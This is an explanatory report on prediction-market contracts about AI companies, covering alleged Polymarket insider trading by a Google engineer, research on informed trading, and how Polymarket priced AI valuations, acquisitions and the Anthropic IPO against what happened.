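The best-known suspect was an account called AlphaRaccoon. Gizmodo's *Polymarket User Accused of $1 Million Insider Trade on Google Search Markets* (2025) reported that it had made more than $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Gemini 3. BeInCrypto, which quotes a post by Haeju Jeong, a blockchain engineer and Polymarket trader, says the winning bet was on the release date of Gemini 3 Flash. But Jeong made the accusation on 4 December, thirteen days before Flash came out, so the bet was almost certainly on the main Gemini 3 model.

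Jeong had noticed AlphaRaccoon because the account won 22 of 23 bets on Year in Search, Google's annual list of trending searches. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that he ran the account, looked up confidential data in an internal Google tool and made about $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed a civil suit over bets on the same list, seeking repayment, fines and a trading ban, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026).

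The charges appear to leave out Gemini. The prosecutors' announcement mentions $2,754,092 risked on markets "related to Google's internal information", which could include a model launch, but the criminal complaint, as quoted in Lee's *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (2026), ties the same sum to about 25 Year in Search outcomes. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), a law firm's analysis of both complaints, also describes only Year in Search bets. The government has therefore not publicly alleged that the reported Gemini profit came from inside information.

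No court has found that Spagnuolo's Year in Search profit came from internal information. On 2 September 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argued that the bets were gambling rather than financial instruments under US commodities law, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. They did not outright deny that he had made money from internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on the motion and no plea.

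The outcome will matter for release contracts too. In 2025 a US appeals court held that confidential business information counts as property under the wire-fraud law only if it has economic value of its own to the business. Sidley also doubts whether bets on search rankings are "swaps", a kind of financial contract the commodities regulator oversees, because the results mainly affect Google's own revenue. Prosecutors might find both points easier to argue for a major AI launch. The date can be valuable to competitors, and a new model can affect the wider market, as it did when Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek released R1.

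Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called betting on its confidential information a serious breach of its policies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). In December 2025, before the charges, The Information reported that more companies were making sure their bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets. Sidley reports that in June 2026 a leading prediction market, which it does not name, said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in high-risk markets.

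### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insiders. If an employee who knows the launch date buys Yes shares, the price rises and everyone else learns something. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told CBS News that it was "a good thing" for insiders to have an edge, according to *War as a Wager* (2026). If the suspected Flash accounts belonged to insiders, their bets may partly explain why the ladder was so accurate.

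An insider earns the most by buying before the price moves, and so has a strong reason to keep it from moving. The account AlphaRaccoon turned $10,647 into nearly $200,000 by backing the singer d4vd as the most searched person of 2025, according to BeInCrypto, so it paid an average of only about 5 cents a share. If the allegations are true, someone who had seen Google's data was buying while the right answer was still priced as a long shot.

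The profits also come from other traders. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for signs of informed trading. Their score combines the size of a bet relative to other people's bets and to the trader's own past bets, its profit, its timing before the event, and how consistently the trader bet in one direction. They flagged 210,718 pairs of an account and a market, in which the trader won 69.9% of the time, and estimated the unusual profits at $143 million. In one of their examples, a trader seemed to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's browser.

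Profit is part of the score, so the method favours winners, which makes the win rate weaker evidence. Mitts and Ofir compared their result with randomly shuffled data and found a difference far too large for chance, but they accept that some flagged trades may be coincidences or one half of a hedge. They consider $143 million almost certainly too low, because their search missed positions under $500 and anyone who kept bets small to avoid attention. Lucky traders flagged by mistake would raise the estimate. The total covers every subject on Polymarket, with no separate figure for AI.

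Fan and colleagues give a further reason not to treat every profitable bet on a date as insider trading. In their geopolitical ladders, a small group of large accounts made most of the money from timing, and some did so too consistently for luck to explain. Yet once the current price was known, the past day's purchases by those accounts, by new accounts or by the largest accounts did not help predict whether an event would happen within three days. Either the price already reflected what the profitable accounts knew, or their skill was in something other than advance knowledge of dates.

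## Contracts on AI company valuations, funding and IPOs

Polymarket's traders also bet on AI companies, including whether a private one would reach a stated value, agree to be bought, or hold an initial public offering (IPO). Many of these contracts had deadlines a year or more away. Apart from the ones on Nvidia, most drew little money in 2025.

| Contract | Volume | Traders | Outcome | Record |
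|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia is the world's largest company on 31 December 2025 | $14 million | 16,352 | Yes | Struct |
| Tesla and xAI announce a merger or takeover by end of 2025 | $42,000 | 206 | No | Struct |
| OpenAI is worth $1 trillion by end of 2025 | $38,000 | 189 | No | Struct |
| Anthropic agrees to be acquired by end of 2025 | $25,000 | 341 | No | Struct |

### What counts as a valuation

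Nvidia's value at any moment is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A private company has no such price between sales of shares to investors, so the OpenAI contract allowed two routes to Yes between 22 June and 31 December 2025. OpenAI could reach $1 trillion on the stock market, or it could raise "a private funding round that values the company at $1 trillion or more". Either way, OpenAI or an overwhelming consensus of credible reporting had to confirm the figure. News of talks was not enough, and a sale of shares by employees probably would not have counted either, because it raises no money for the company.

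The rule does not specify whether the valuation includes the new investment. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026?* (2026) described a coming funding round that would value Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at $900 billion before the investment. Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* reported that the completed round valued it at $965 billion after the investment. A contract with a $950 billion threshold could have resolved differently depending on which figure counted.

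Under such a rule, a bet on a private company's value is mostly a bet on its next funding round. By April 2026 people could also bet on the round itself. Struct's *Anthropic Markets* shows that on 27 April traders gave Anthropic a 10% chance of closing its next round by 30 June and a 56% chance by the end of the year. The $965 billion round came in May. If it closed by that 30 June deadline, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, though very few people had traded the contract.

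Nvidia's contract had 86 times as many traders as OpenAI's. According to Struct, a version for 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's 17% fall, had drawn only $406,000 from 739 traders. For the end of 2026, Kubinec found Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, tied at 36% in December 2025.

People who bet on an IPO of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost money because of a rule about acquisitions. Orrery's *The market moved* lists a contract on an xAI IPO in 2025, priced at zero. A later contract gave the company until the end of 2026, but SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Sacra's *xAI*. Accrue's *IPOs before 2027?* reproduces the rule, under which an acquired company counts as a No. PolymarketScan's *xAI IPO before 2027?* shows the contract as already resolved, with Yes at 1.4 cents. SpaceX's own shares began trading on 12 June 2026, which let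 the public invest in xAI's business that year, but a bet on an xAI IPO still lost.

### The December 2025 prices

Kubinec also recorded prices for four events with a deadline of 31 December 2026. He names Polymarket as the source of the three acquisition prices. He attributes the OpenAI IPO price only to "bettors", though the surrounding prices come from Polymarket. Because the deadline has not passed, the table gives the Brier score each price would receive if the event happens and if it doesn't.

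| Event by 31 December 2026 | Price in December 2025 | Later price | Score if No | Score if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI goes public | 33% | 53% (24 June) | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity agrees to be acquired | 41% | 25.5% (June) | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Anthropic agrees to be acquired | 36% | 3% (August) | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| OpenAI agrees to be acquired | 29% | 7.2% (June) | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The later IPO price comes from Armani (2026), in *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs*, an analysis for the blockchain-data company Dune. Accrue has the June acquisition prices, and the August price is from Polymarket's *Anthropic acquired before 2027?*

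OpenAI had not gone public by 5 December 2026. Polymarket's *OpenAI IPO by...?* (2025), which opened on 29 October 2025, stood at 27% in May 2026 and had risen to 71% by 2 June, after reports of a confidential filing. It fell to 53% in three weeks and below 20% by mid-August. If OpenAI does not list by the end of the year, 33% will look like a reasonable forecast.

The acquisition prices are harder to defend. An announced agreement is enough for a contract to resolve Yes, even if the sale later collapses, but someone still has to agree to buy the whole company. Kubinec objected at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the most valuable private companies in the world, which made a purchase very difficult. Anthropic has since become a listed company worth well over a trillion dollars, so a takeover agreement by 31 December is close to impossible. Perplexity, an AI search company, was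 a more plausible target, and its last recorded price is from June.

If all three acquisition contracts resolve No, their average score will be 0.13, compared with 0.0025 for a forecaster who gave each a 5% chance. If the three events were independent, the December prices implied a 73% chance that at least one of the companies would agree to a sale.

A broader test will be possible in January 2027. In June, Accrue listed prices for ten companies in the same acquisition event, including Zoom at 20.5%, BP at 13.5% and the drug developer Viking Therapeutics at 45.5%. The prices add up to about 214%, so traders expected roughly two of these companies to agree to a sale by the end of the year. If at most one does, that will be some evidence that Polymarket's traders overestimate the chance of takeovers in general, not only those of AI companies.

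### Why long-dated prices can stay wrong

Betting ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. If the money could earn 4%, a trader who is certain that nobody will buy OpenAI within a year still gives up that interest by betting against an acquisition.

| | No at 71 cents | No at 97 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if there is no acquisition | 29 cents | 3 cents |
| Interest forgone over a year | 2.8 cents | 3.9 cents |
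| Gain compared with earning interest | 26.2 cents | −0.9 cents |

If interest is 4% and a contract has a year to run, a trader who buys No at 97 cents earns less than a saver, even if No is certain to win. The Yes price can therefore stay anywhere below about 3.8 cents for an event with no chance of happening.

At 71 cents, No is worth buying for anyone who puts the chance of an acquisition below about 26%. Forgone interest accounts for only about 3 of the 29 cents between that price and the $1 payout. Some traders want a higher return to cover the risk of a disputed result or a failure of the exchange. A trader who wants 20% a year would buy No only if they put the chance of an acquisition below about 15%, so even that return explains only about half of the 29 cents.

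There is no evidence that Polymarket paid interest on these acquisition positions. If it had paid the same 4%, the trader would have lost no interest by waiting and would have earned the full 3 cents on top of it by buying No at 97 cents. Prices of very unlikely events could then have fallen closer to zero. The 29% price would hardly have changed, because lost interest was not the main obstacle to correcting it.

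Traders can also sell early. A No share on Anthropic's acquisition cost about 64 cents in December 2025 and about 92 cents around June, according to Struct. A trader who bought in December and sold around June would have made about 44%, before trading costs.

A better explanation for the high prices is that few well-informed people were trading. Kubinec points out that Polymarket advertises heavily to ordinary people, who probably know nothing special about a company's plans. The order book for Perplexity was also thin. Struct's *Will Perplexity AI be acquired before 2027?* shows 732 traders and $2.4 million of volume, but only $7,981 of liquidity, the money in offers waiting to trade. A professional investor could not have placed a large bet near the listed price, but a few thousand dollars might have been enough to push a bad price down. The price stayed high, which suggests that few people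 tried.

Prices can also remain different across exchanges. On 24 June 2026, Armani found an Anthropic IPO by the end of the year priced at 74% on Polymarket and 89% on Kalshi. Kalshi settles when the company confirms the IPO and Polymarket when the shares start trading, but these events are usually only one or two business days apart. In principle, a trader could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 74 cents and No on Kalshi for 11 cents. The pair cost 85 cents and would pay a dollar unless the company confirmed the IPO just before the deadline and the shares started trading just after it.

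Armani says that in practice the two exchanges have separate users and nobody closes the gap by trading. The law is part of the reason. The Information reported in 2026 that Polymarket offered its contracts on private companies only to customers outside the United States.

### Anthropic's IPO

Polymarket opened *Anthropic IPO Closing Market Cap* on 22 September 2025. Traders could bet on one of six brackets for the company's value at the end of its first trading day, from under $100 billion to $600 billion or more, or on no IPO by 30 June 2026.

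The brackets show what Polymarket thought worth listing, not what traders believed. The top one looked high. In December 2025, *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) put Anthropic's valuation at almost $300 billion and cited a Financial Times report that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for an IPO that could come as soon as 2026. Anthropic said it had not decided when or whether to go public.

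Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was almost three times the minimum for the top bracket, but anyone who held that bracket to the end lost because the IPO came almost five months after the deadline.

The records contain no 2025 prices for this event, so we don't know how many traders expected a listing in 2026. The earliest price, from March 2026, put the chance at 36.5% in PolyPulse's *Anthropic IPO before 2027?* market. The price had doubled to 74% by late June and was 68% in early November. These forecasts score 0.40, 0.07 and 0.10. Traders became much better informed during the spring, but even after Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, they still saw about a one-in-three chance of no IPO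 that year.

In early November, prices for contracts with successive deadlines also implied a forecast of the IPO date. The implied chance of an IPO was 9% by 18 November, 23% by 19 November and 42% by 20 November. Traders therefore gave 19 November, the correct day, a 14% chance and 20 November a 19% chance, the highest for any single day. Some of these prices were very rough. For the 23 November deadline, Yes cost 62 cents and No cost 65 cents, a total of 127 cents for a pair worth a dollar.

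By then, traders gave a 65.5% chance to a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion and 18% to the bracket above it, according to Polymarket. The offer price implies a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, at the bottom edge of the favoured bracket, and the reported first-day value is at the top edge. Both figures are rounded and too close to the edges to tell which contract won, but the forecast was close.

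### The "supply chain risk" designation

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post on prediction markets, reported that the price of a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% in reaction, then recovered to 83%.

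According to the blog, this was because the designation was less damaging than it first sounded. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Since Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts, that could have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing power. Anthropic argued that contractors only had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the lawyers who commented mostly agreed. Traders gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving. The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, and Claude rose to first place in the App Store.

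The price of a contract like this reflects only the chance that a company's value will cross one threshold. It is most sensitive to changes in the company's expected value when that value is close to the threshold, as Anthropic's was. On Ventuals, an exchange with a contract that tracks Anthropic's estimated value, the estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within days. If traders had expected a value of $2 trillion, a $75 billion drop would hardly have moved the Polymarket price.

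The similar pattern on Ventuals makes it more likely that the fall and recovery reflected a real change of opinion. The Polymarket price alone is weak evidence, because a few small trades could have caused both moves. Accrue's *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026?* puts the contract's total volume at only $32,000. Anthropic's funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, far above the threshold, so a trader who had bought Yes at 76 cents stood to gain 24 cents a share.
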